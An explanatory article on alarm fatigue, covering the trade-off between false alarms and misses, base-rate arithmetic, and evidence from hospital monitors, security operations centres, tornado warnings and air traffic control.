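# Alarm fatigue and the trade-off between false alarms and missed incidents

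## What are false alarms and misses, and why are most alarms false?

An alarm system watches a stream of events and alerts a person when one looks dangerous. Hospitals use these systems to monitor patients' hearts and lungs, nuclear sites to monitor their fences, and companies to monitor their computer networks. AI developers now use them to monitor how their models are used. All of these systems make mistakes. A false alarm sounds when the incident it is meant to detect isn't happening, and a miss is a real incident that raises no alarm. A system that catches more incidents usually raises more false alarms, and people who receive many alarms that needed no action may respond to later ones slowly or not at all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue.

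In *Alarm Fatigue*, Issitt (2024) dates the first documented study of alarm fatigue to 1974, when the Emergency Care Research Institute, a US non-profit, reported on machines for warming patients with hypothermia. Lights on the machines blinked continually, whether or not there was a risk of burns, and nurses stopped noticing them. The problem became more widely known after a heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, linked 80 deaths and 13 severe injuries between 2009 and 2012 to alarm fatigue.

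### From event to action

Suppose the heart rate of a patient in intensive care drops to 45 beats a minute. Electrodes on the chest are the sensor. They pick up the heart's electrical signal, and software in the bedside monitor turns it into a rate. The monitor compares the rate with a threshold, the level of evidence at which a detector raises an alarm. If the threshold is 50 and the rate stays below it for a few seconds, the monitor beeps. A nurse, the operator, hears the beep and either looks at the patient and acts, or escalates the alarm by passing it to someone with the authority to take a more drastic step.

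At the moment of the beep, or of the silence, there are four possibilities.

| | The monitor raises an alarm | The monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The incident is happening** | Correct alarm, or hit | Miss |
| **The incident is not happening** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of real incidents that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one. Both rates measure only the machine's performance, and people can still fail to respond after an alarm sounds.

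An unanswered alarm is a correct alarm that nobody acts on in time. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe a case in Boston in 2010 in which several low-heart-rate alarms sounded before a patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, describe another case at the American retailer Target in 2013. Detection software that had cost the company $1.6 million picked up malware that thieves had installed to steal customers' card data. Staff at Target's monitoring centre in Bangalore saw the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Both cases would count as hits in a test of the detector. A more sensitive detector would not have helped in either case, and could have made matters worse by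 adding alarms.

False alarms can come from harmless activity or faulty equipment. In one recording that Drew and colleagues examined, a patient who was probably doing something like brushing their teeth produced a signal that mimicked a dangerous heart rhythm. This is called a nuisance alarm, a false alarm with a real but harmless cause. In another recording, a failing electrode set off the same type of alarm. Replacing the electrode fixes that fault, but maintenance can't prevent alarms caused by patients' ordinary activities.

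*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) describes alarm fatigue as a desensitisation of staff that has many causes and goes with late, inadequate or absent responses. Alarm fatigue develops only after repeated alarms that required no action. Part of it is workload, and part is lost trust after false alarms, known as the cry-wolf effect. Two other problems are easily confused with it. A guard who watches a quiet camera feed for hours becomes less likely to notice an intruder because so little happens, even if no alarm has ever sounded. Shorter shifts are the obvious remedy. In a crisis, operators can also face a flood of correct alarms. A burst pipe in a chemical plant may push dozens of readings past their limits within a minute, and an operator who trusts every one of those alarms still cannot read them fast enough.

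### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose a detector scores each event by how suspicious it looks and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Harmless events mostly score low and real incidents mostly score high, but sensors are noisy and events vary, so some harmless events score higher than some incidents. A false alarm is a harmless event that scores above the threshold, and a miss is an incident that scores below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Moving the threshold can't reduce both, because it doesn't change how the events score.

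If the hills are bell curves of equal width with peaks two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of a hill's width), a line midway between the peaks catches 84% of incidents and flags 16% of harmless events. Moving the line up to the peak of the incident hill cuts the false alarm rate to 2.3%, but the hit rate drops to 50%. With a better detector that separates the peaks by three standard deviations, the same line keeps the false alarm rate at 2.3% and brings the hit rate back to 84%.

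This is the picture behind signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) explain in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that the theory describes a detector by its sensitivity, which is the distance between the hills, and its response criterion, which is the position of the line. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every position of the line gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the criterion moves a detector along its curve, and greater sensitivity raises the curve.

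A detector is useless at either end of such a curve. With the line far to the right, it raises no false alarms but also gets no hits, and with the line far to the left, it flags everything. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates the second case with a clown detector that responds to any large red nose. It detects every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. He adds, as a baseline, that a detector that raises alarms at random on half of all events, for instance, has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 50% each. Any detector worth having must have a higher hit rate than random alarms would at the same false alarm rate.

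A threshold can also be a written pattern rather than a number. Much security software uses signatures, which are patterns that match known attacks. A more general signature catches more variants of an attack but also matches more innocent traffic. Analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed complained about this, calling some signatures "loosely written". *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that makers of hospital monitors deliberately set alarms to low specificity, accepting a high false alarm rate, presumably because a missed cardiac arrest does far more harm than an unnecessary walk to the bedside.

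### Precision, and a worked example

A nurse or guard who hears an alarm wants to know whether this alarm is real. Neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate answers that. The answer is the precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which the medical literature calls the positive predictive value. It depends on the detector and also on the base rate, the share of all monitored events that are real incidents. Write *b* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate:

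$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{correct alarms} + \text{false alarms}} = \frac{b \times H}{b \times H + (1-b) \times F}$$

A hypothetical system monitors 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are real incidents, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. Its detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

- Of the 100 incidents, 95 raise a correct alarm and 5 are misses.
- Of the 999,900 harmless events, 1% raise a false alarm, which makes 9,999.
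- There are 10,094 alarms in total, and 95 of them are correct, so the precision is about 0.9%.

The operator has to check roughly 106 alarms for each real incident, even though the detector is accurate by ordinary standards and classifies about 99% of events correctly. Most alarms are false because harmless events are so much more common than real incidents that 1% of them is far more than 95% of the incidents.

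People often confuse the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, with the share of alarms that are false. Here the first is 1% and the second is 99%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the 1% to a customer whose staff find that nearly every alarm is false. Manzey and colleagues point out that operators can estimate precision, the share of alarms that are real, more or less accurately from experience, but not the underlying hit rate and false alarm rate. Silence is extremely trustworthy in this example, since only 5 of the 989,906 silent events are incidents.

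Most alarms are false mainly because incidents are rare. The same detector has a precision of 91% when one event in ten is an incident, 49% when one in a hundred is, and the 0.9% above when one in ten thousand is. As a rule of thumb, half of all alarms are false when the false alarm rate is about equal to the base rate multiplied by the hit rate. For the million-event stream, that means a false alarm rate near 1 in 10,500, about a hundred times lower than the detector's 1%.

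Raising the threshold can achieve this, but more incidents will be missed. If the hills are equal bell curves, a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% imply that their peaks are almost four standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold along those same hills gives the following results for the million events.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
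| 10% | 99.6% | 99,990 | 0 or 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 9,999 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | about 1,000 | 19 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60% | about 100 | 40 | 37.5% |

In the bottom row, the operator has a manageable 160 alarms, but 40 incidents go undetected. A better detector, with peaks five standard deviations apart and its line three standard deviations above the harmless peak, misses about 2 incidents and raises about 1,350 false alarms. Both numbers are lower than in the 1% row, but the detector's precision is still only about 7%.

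### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection, the automated search of computer records for signs of an attacker. He started with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is (its base rate), an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

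His imagined computer installation is small, with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who has other duties. The installation writes 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events a day, and two of those are intrusions.

If the detector catches every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day and a precision of 66%. A rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms a day against two correct ones, which lowers precision to 2%. Axelsson thinks nobody will care by then when the alarm goes off. If the false alarm rate stays at 1 in 100,000 but the hit rate falls from 100% to 70%, precision drops only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson calls the false alarm rate the limiting factor because it affects how far the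 officer can trust an alarm much more than the hit rate does. He concludes that designers should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect, rather than the far larger number of harmless events that might have set off the alarm.

Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests of detectors. Several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so in his scenario between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be correct. Detectors that flag whatever is unusual did worst. Some that match known attacks nearly met his requirement, although some of that evidence came from simulated traffic, and US export restrictions kept him from examining the data.

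The scenario has weaknesses, most of which he lists himself. He assumes two intrusions a day. The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on treating ten log records as one event, and someone who counted hours or user sessions would get a different figure. He also assumes that an officer will tolerate at most half of all alarms being false, a limit he took from research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants because nobody had run the experiment on security staff. Different assumptions would change the exact number, but most alarms will still be false wherever real incidents are much rarer than the detector's mistakes on harmless events.

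### What counts of real alarms have found

Studies in hospitals and security centres have found that a large majority of alarms lead to nothing, but the studies do not all define "false" the same way.

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm for all 461 patients in the five adult intensive care units of one San Francisco medical centre during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms covering six types of heart-rhythm disturbance, and counted an alarm as false if the disturbance it named had not occurred. They found that 11,251 of these alarms, or 88.8%, were false. For each alarm they had seven electrical traces of the heart, and they could also consult the patient's record and any blood pressure and oxygen readings. Pairs of raters judged 300 of the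 alarms separately and agreed on 95% of them.

That makes the precision about 11%. Drew and colleagues call the 88.8% a false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false. It is not comparable with the 1% in the million-event example, which is the share of harmless events that raised an alarm. Calculating that share would require a count of the harmless events that raised no alarm. The study also could not count misses, because the raters looked only at moments when an alarm had gone off.

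The average also depends heavily on one patient, who accounted for 5,725 of the month's judged alarms, 45% of the total. This patient's heartbeats made only small marks on most of the traces, so the software undercounted them and kept raising alarms for a slow or stopped heart. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and lethal rhythm, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow one. It looks as if a better detector could avoid some of these false alarms with the same sensors, because in 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was visible on at least one of the seven traces. Drew and colleagues urge manufacturers to use all of the traces, though their study did not test whether doing so would cause new misses.

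Many of the correct alarms were not useful either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, there were 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a run of fast beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Only 12 of those episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. If alarms for episodes that needed no treatment had also been counted as false, the share of false alarms would have been higher than 88.8%.

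More recent hospital research tends to use that broader test. Klopfenstein and colleagues, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, count an alarm as actionable only if staff intervene within a set time to counter the patient's decline. They cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable, but their own paper proposes a method for labelling alarms and gives no new count. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reports that about 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable or clinically irrelevant in older observational studies, and up to 94% in newer syntheses. Issitt takes the same 72% to 99% range from a nursing website but gives it as the share of hospital alarms that are *false*, which is a stronger claim. The meaning probably changed as people repeated the figure. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in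 *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, logged 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, about one every 30 seconds in the two busier ones, but their primary measures were how often alarms occurred and how quickly staff confirmed them, not how many were false or actionable.

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper on computer security rests on much weaker evidence than the San Francisco figure. It comes from one lead analyst, who told the interviewers that 99% of the alarms at one centre were false and that staff still had to look at them. The researchers surveyed 20 people online who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks, and then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres, most of them in the UK. They recruited through senior managers and claim no statistical significance. In the survey, 14 of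 the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 2 disagreed. Individual respondents' estimates varied widely. One put real threats at 1 in 100 alerts, and another at 50 in 200.

In the interviews, some analysts reserved "false alarm" for cases with no security-related event behind them. They used "benign trigger" when a rule had matched exactly what it describes but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, one set of rules flags outdated versions of Java, a common software platform, which many companies run knowingly. Whether such an alarm is false depends on the rule's purpose. The alarm is correct if the rule exists to find vulnerable software, but it is a nuisance alarm if the rule exists to find attackers. A clearer nuisance alarm came from a rule that searched for the words "drop table", a command that can delete part of a database, and fired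 whenever one customer sold a certain piece of furniture. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers make up most of the 99%, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the tools detect what their rules describe.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted alerts instead of relying on such estimates. They analysed 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the security centre of a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois, and matched them with investigators' reports on the 11 attacks that succeeded in that period. About 0.01% of the alerts related to those attacks, 49% were benign triggers, and at least another 27% came from failed attacks. The same detector's precision is therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as true alarms, and at least 27% if attempts count too. The network alerts could not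 reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks. The centre guards an unusually open research network, and the count excludes alerts from software on individual machines, so other organisations may see a different mix.

A share of 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, the same base rate as in the million-event example, but these alerts have already passed one detector. Base rates in laboratory tests can be much higher. *SIR-Bench* (2026) uses 794 cases to test an AI agent that investigates security alerts, and 475 of them (60%) are real incidents. The agent missed 14 of those and wrongly flagged 85 of the 319 harmless cases, for a hit rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 27%. Of the cases it flagged, 84% were real. On a million alerts with the Illinois base rate, the same hit and false alarm rates would yield 97 correct alarms and about 266,000 false ones. This estimate is rough because the harmless cases in a benchmark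 may not resemble those at a working centre, but most of the drop in the share of alarms that are real comes from the lower base rate.

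## Do people respond less when most alarms are false?

In laboratory experiments, people leave more alarms unanswered when a larger share of the alarms are false, especially if they can't check which ones are real. Most of the effect disappears when checking is easy, but some of it returns when people have extra work to do. The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Nurses are slower to reach patients whose monitors alarm often, but false alarms may not be the reason. Studies of tornado warnings have had conflicting results, and a study of air traffic controllers found no harmful effect.

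### Experiments with unreliable alarms

In his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a series of experiments on how false alarms affect people's fear and their willingness to protect themselves. In one of them, participants received three successive warnings over three minutes while waiting for an electric shock. They could protect themselves at any point before the shock, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. These participants faced the danger themselves, whereas nurses, guards and security analysts answer alarms on someone else's behalf while doing other work. Later experiments come closer to that situation.

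In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) interrupted 138 students with alarms as they worked on a task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms proved true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on how often students responded.

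Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they turn out to be real, does badly on both accuracy and incidents caught if the operator can't tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real. An operator who answers 25 at random will answer about 6 real alarms and 19 false ones, and will make about 62 correct decisions, counting the false alarms they rightly ignored. Ignoring every alarm would give 75 correct decisions, and answering every alarm would catch all 25 incidents.

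Response speed may fall more abruptly than the number of responses. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were real but shifted to slow responses when only 25% were.

Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own, with 256 participants in total. Participants played operators in a simulated chemical plant, where they had to order chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, and also check the quality of containers that came past at about six a minute. The alarm system showed a red light if it judged a container faulty and a green light if it did not. The participant could then send the container for rework or let it pass. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for either kind of mistake, and the points counted towards their pay.

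The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40% throughout. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, from roughly 5% to 82%, to produce alarms with a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They randomly assigned participants to these levels. Everyone practised on 100 containers with feedback, after which most could estimate the detector's hits and false alarms quite closely. The researchers then told them the true numbers, so anyone who ignored the alarms after that did so with accurate information.

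When the 56 participants in one experiment had no way to check an alarm, their response rates depended heavily on precision, the share of alarms that were correct. By the second half of the session, participants whose alarms were correct 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were correct 70% or 90% of the time answered almost all. Precision accounted for about 54% of the variation in response rates between participants (a partial eta squared of 0.54).

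Most individuals did not follow probability matching, although the averages look as if they did. Of the 35 people whose alarms were at most 50% correct, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. Those who answered some tended to answer more than matching would predict, such as about 66% when half of the alarms were real. The all-or-nothing strategy of answering nearly all alarms or almost none was much more common here than among Bliss's students. Whether people can check an alarm may be part of the reason. In a later review of his own experiments, Bliss found that at most 12% of people used such a strategy when they could check alarms, and up to 52% did when they couldn't.

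Manzey and colleagues studied checking by letting 80 new participants open a menu and view a heat image of the container. The image always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds away from the participants' arithmetic. In two further experiments, the check was slower or participants had a third task, opening and closing valves in the right order.

| Conditions | Participants | What happened when 90% of alarms were false |
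|---|---|---|
| No way to check an alarm | 56 | Participants answered about 16% of alarms in the second half |
| Check takes about 8 seconds | 80 | Participants checked almost all alarms, and nobody ignored nine in ten |
| Check takes about 14 seconds | 60 | Checking fell slightly, and one person of 12 ignored more than 80% of alarms |
| Check available, plus a third task | 60 | Participants ignored most alarms, and 3 people of 12 ignored more than 90% |

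The check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect, and the effect barely returned when the check took nearly twice as long. It returned much more strongly when participants had a third task, but only where alarms were nearly always false. When 30% of alarms were real, participants with the third task still checked most alarms.

Checking slowed participants down. When at most 50% of alarms were correct, participants who could check them completed about 60 orders for chemicals per block, against about 75 for those who couldn't. But the participants who could check made very few mistakes. With a precision of 10%, they handled 98% of alarms correctly, while those with a precision of 70% handled only 82% correctly because they trusted the alarm more often and skipped the check.

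People also seem to mind missing a real problem more than responding to a false alarm. An operator who obeys an alarm that is 90% likely to be real runs the same 10% risk of error as one who ignores an alarm that is 90% likely to be false. Participants mostly accepted the risk of reworking a good container but spent eight seconds to avoid the risk of letting a bad one through, even though the points gave them no reason to treat the two differently. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant made misses feel more serious, or that people generally find it easier to forgive themselves for following a machine's advice than for ignoring it.

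The evidence that checking helps comes from comparing separate experiments. The researchers randomised precision within each one, but not who could check, and the maximum bonus was €15 in the experiment with checks and €8 in the one without. The difference in behaviour looks too large for the bonuses to explain. A bigger weakness is that the results may not apply to real alarm systems. The participants were students who worked for less than half an hour, and a check always gave them the right answer. In the least precise condition, 10% of alarms were true, which is about the same as for the heart monitors in San Francisco but roughly ten times the share in the million-event example.

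### Trusting the silence

An alarm system is supposed to prompt operators to act when something is wrong and let them get on with other work when nothing is. The psychologist Joachim Meyer uses "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for refraining from action as long as there is none. A nurse who goes to the bedside when the monitor beeps is complying, and a nurse who writes up notes because the monitor is quiet is relying on it.

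Meyer argued that false alarms mainly damage compliance and misses mainly damage reliance. Manzey and colleagues' results broadly fit this. Without a way to check the signals, every participant trusted the green light as long as at least 86% of green lights were correct, however many red lights were false. When only 41% of green lights were correct, two participants treated more than 90% of them as alarms.

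When participants could check, they were far more sensitive to misses. As the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, they went from checking no green lights to checking about 40% of them. Participants who were busier because they had a third task relied on the green lights more, checking only about 9% after the same drop in accuracy.

These experiments can't show whether false alarms also reduce reliance. Because the researchers varied only the base rate, the participants who had the most false alarms also had the most reason to trust the system when it was silent, which could hide any loss of reliance. Manzey and colleagues cite other experiments, including one by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in 2007, in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. If that is right, false alarms also create extra work, because operators who no longer trust silence to mean that nothing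 is wrong have to keep watching the raw data themselves.

Wickens and Dixon argued in a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments that an aid can be so unreliable that people do better without it. The simulated plant shows how this can happen. When precision was 10%, about 5% of containers were faulty. Obeying every light would have led to the right decision 61% of the time. Letting every container through would have been right 95% of the time, but would have missed every faulty one.

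When incidents are rare, a detector's overall reliability is a poor guide to how people will treat its alarms. In the million-event example, the operator gets 10,094 alarms, nearly all of them false, and hardly notices the 989,901 harmless events for which the detector correctly stayed silent.

### Nurses and monitor alarms

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours to find out whether nurses respond more slowly to a patient whose monitor has recently raised many alarms that needed no action. About 87% of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care, and 99% of those on the general ward, needed no action.

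The researchers timed how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after an alarm sounded with no clinician present. They included only alarm types that could signal a threat to life, and compared response times for 647 alarms by how many alarms needing no action had sounded in the previous two hours.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
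|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after 80 or more such alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The bottom row is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and its difference from the middle row was not statistically significant in either place.

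The statistical test compared alarms within each nurse's own sessions, so the result isn't simply due to slow nurses having noisier patients. Workload could still explain it, because a patient whose monitor alarms constantly may be sicker and need more care, or the nurse may be busy with somebody else. The sample was too small to adjust for either. The nurses also knew they were on camera, although only four said this made them faster.

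It isn't clear that the slower responses did any harm, either. Bonafide and colleagues classed an alarm as potentially critical by its type alone, and hardly any of the alarms turned out to need action. A nurse who had just seen a baby kick off a sensor might have good reason to finish feeding another baby first. Too few real emergencies occurred to show how nurses respond to them. The messages on the nurses' phones gave only a room number and the word "monitor", so they often had to walk to the room to check an alarm. That puts them somewhere between the participants who couldn't check at all and those who had to spend eight seconds checking.

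There is little other hospital evidence. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covered 24 observational studies, of which only two had tested whether nurses with more alarms respond more slowly. One was the Philadelphia study. In the other, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses on an adult ward took about 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and about 45 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. They found no link between response time and how many false alarms the nurses had received. The difference is small, and it seems to come from the number of alarms more than from how many were false.

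Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses with 100 patients at the same hospital. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical, and nurses responded to those in about a minute on average. This suggests that nurses can often pick out the alarms that matter even when more than 99% don't. According to Fierce Healthcare's report on the same study, nurses responded faster early in a shift and when they had only one patient, which may be because of workload and tiredness. They were also faster if they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention, and if they had less than a year's experience. Both findings fit the idea that people learn what to expect from past alarms, although a patient who has already needed help is also more likely to need it again.

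### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false, so if the cry-wolf effect is strong outside the laboratory, it should be visible in how people respond to them. Meteorologists call the share of warnings that no tornado follows the false alarm ratio, which is different from the false alarm rate. A false alarm ratio of 75% means a precision of 25%.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They estimated that false alarms affect casualties about as much as the length of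 advance warning does. By their estimates, the National Weather Service could not save lives just by warning more often, because any gain from detecting more tornadoes would be lost as people stopped taking shelter.

Simmons and Sutter's finding that tornadoes are deadlier in areas with many false alarms is the most worrying result from the field, because warnings are meant to prevent deaths. But they observed casualties, not how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier and that a regression can't fully control for.

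Surveys measure people's behaviour more directly, and their results conflict. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. The county's actual false alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action. Oddly, it did not predict how common people *thought* false alarms were. The actual and perceived ratios should rise together if people stop taking shelter because they have noticed too many false alarms.

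Part of the explanation may be that people define false alarms differently. The weather service counts a warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area during the warned time. Trainor and colleagues found that the public's definitions vary widely. Some respondents considered a warning false if the storm didn't threaten their own property, which could include a warning for a tornado that killed someone ten miles away. The county ratio may also stand in for some other local difference that affects behaviour.

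For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and matched them with five years of warning records for their counties. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who *believed* that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously.

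This is good evidence against a large effect in that region, but weaker evidence that there was no effect. The average county ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, so there were few people with reliable warnings to compare them with. Respondents also reported their own behaviour, sometimes long after the event.

Lim and colleagues list other studies on both sides. In 2015 Ripberger and colleagues found that false alarms and misses both lowered trust in the weather service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. The same year, LeClerc and Joslyn found that reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether people complied with winter weather warnings. There may be a cry-wolf effect for tornadoes, but the evidence doesn't support any particular estimate of its size. Households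 also differ from nurses and analysts because they receive few warnings, which makes overload unlikely, and because the people deciding whether to take shelter are the ones at risk if they choose wrongly.

### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Earlier accounts had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined flight tracks and controllers' actions around 495 real-world alerts. Of these, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%.

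Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but this does not seem to have been a cry-wolf effect. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They probably ignored alerts because they already knew the alerts were false or had already dealt with the problem.

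The controllers' results don't show that experts are immune to the effects of false alarms. Controllers can quickly check an alert by looking at the aircraft on their screens, and 55% of their alerts were correct, a far higher share than with most hospital monitors. The laboratory experiments would also predict little harm under those conditions. The controllers did less well with conflicts that were hard to picture from the flight paths. In those cases, they relied on the system more but complied with its alerts less.

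### Lost trust, workload and rarity

To show that false alarms cause people to respond less, researchers need to randomly assign people to different shares of false alarms. The experiments with the simulated plant did this. The hospital and air traffic studies only observed what happened, and the tornado studies compared places that differ in many ways. A field trial could randomly give some wards more precise monitors and then measure how fast nurses reach patients who need help. Programmes to reduce hospital alarms come closer to such a trial, but five of the eight in the 2016 systematic review changed several things at once.

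Even a well-run trial might not show why people respond less. They may have learned not to trust the alarm, they may have too much else to do, or they may expect to find nothing because real incidents are rare.

Trust and workload usually change together, because removing false alarms leaves fewer alarms and makes the rest more believable. Comparing wards with the same precision but different numbers of alarms could separate the two. For example, one ward might have 10 alarms a shift, 1 of them real, and another 100, 10 of them real. If nurses respond more slowly on the ward with 100, lost trust can't easily be the reason. In Voepel-Lewis's study, the number of alarms mattered and the number of false ones didn't, which points towards workload.

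The simulated plant gives the clearest evidence that lost trust also matters. When participants had no way to check the alarms, they all did the same tasks at the same pace, yet those with imprecise alarms ignored far more alarms. A heavier workload reduces responses further, as the experiment with a third task showed and as Bliss and Dunn had found in 2000. The effects of lost trust and workload therefore add up, and may multiply. People can check a dubious alarm when they have time, but when they are busy they rely on whether they expect it to be real.

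The rarity of real incidents is a separate problem, because it can cause even people who trust the alarm and check to miss them. In a 2005 visual search experiment, Wolfe and colleagues found that people looking for a target in cluttered images miss it more often when targets are rare. They get used to finding nothing and tend to stop looking too soon. This can happen without an alarm system, for example to a baggage screener who sees one weapon in thousands of bags.

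This affects how far one can trust the good results of checking. In the simulated plant, the heat image always settled whether an alarm was real. A security analyst has to read through ambiguous records, and if 105 of the last 106 investigations found nothing, the analyst may close the one about a real attack too quickly. This failure would be harder to spot than an unopened alarm, because the log would show that someone had dealt with the alarm.

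The simulated plant experiment can't separate the effect of rare faults from the effect of lost trust, because the researchers lowered precision by making faulty containers rarer. Another experiment could separate them by adding false alarms while keeping the number of real incidents constant, provided the extra alarms didn't add to the workload. If people then responded less, rarity alone couldn't be the cause.

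### When is it reasonable to ignore an alarm?

Suppose an operator can't tell which alarms are real. Answering one is worthwhile if

$$\text{precision} \times \text{loss avoided by answering a real alarm} > \text{cost of answering}$$

In the simulated plant, participants lost two points for either kind of mistake, so answering was the better choice only when more than half of the alarms were real. Ignoring nearly every alarm when only 10% were real therefore made sense under this scoring. It also left more time for arithmetic, and participants with imprecise alarms did complete more orders. Manzey and colleagues call this choice rational, though not from the point of view of safety. Participants who answered a random selection of alarms did worse than they could have.

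Responding is usually worthwhile even when most alarms are false, because most real incidents do far more harm than a wasted response. In the million-event example, an analyst has to check about 106 alarms to find one incident. At five minutes per check, that takes about nine hours. Ignoring the alarms is reasonable only if catching an incident is worth less than those nine hours, which isn't the case for an attempted theft of customers' card data.

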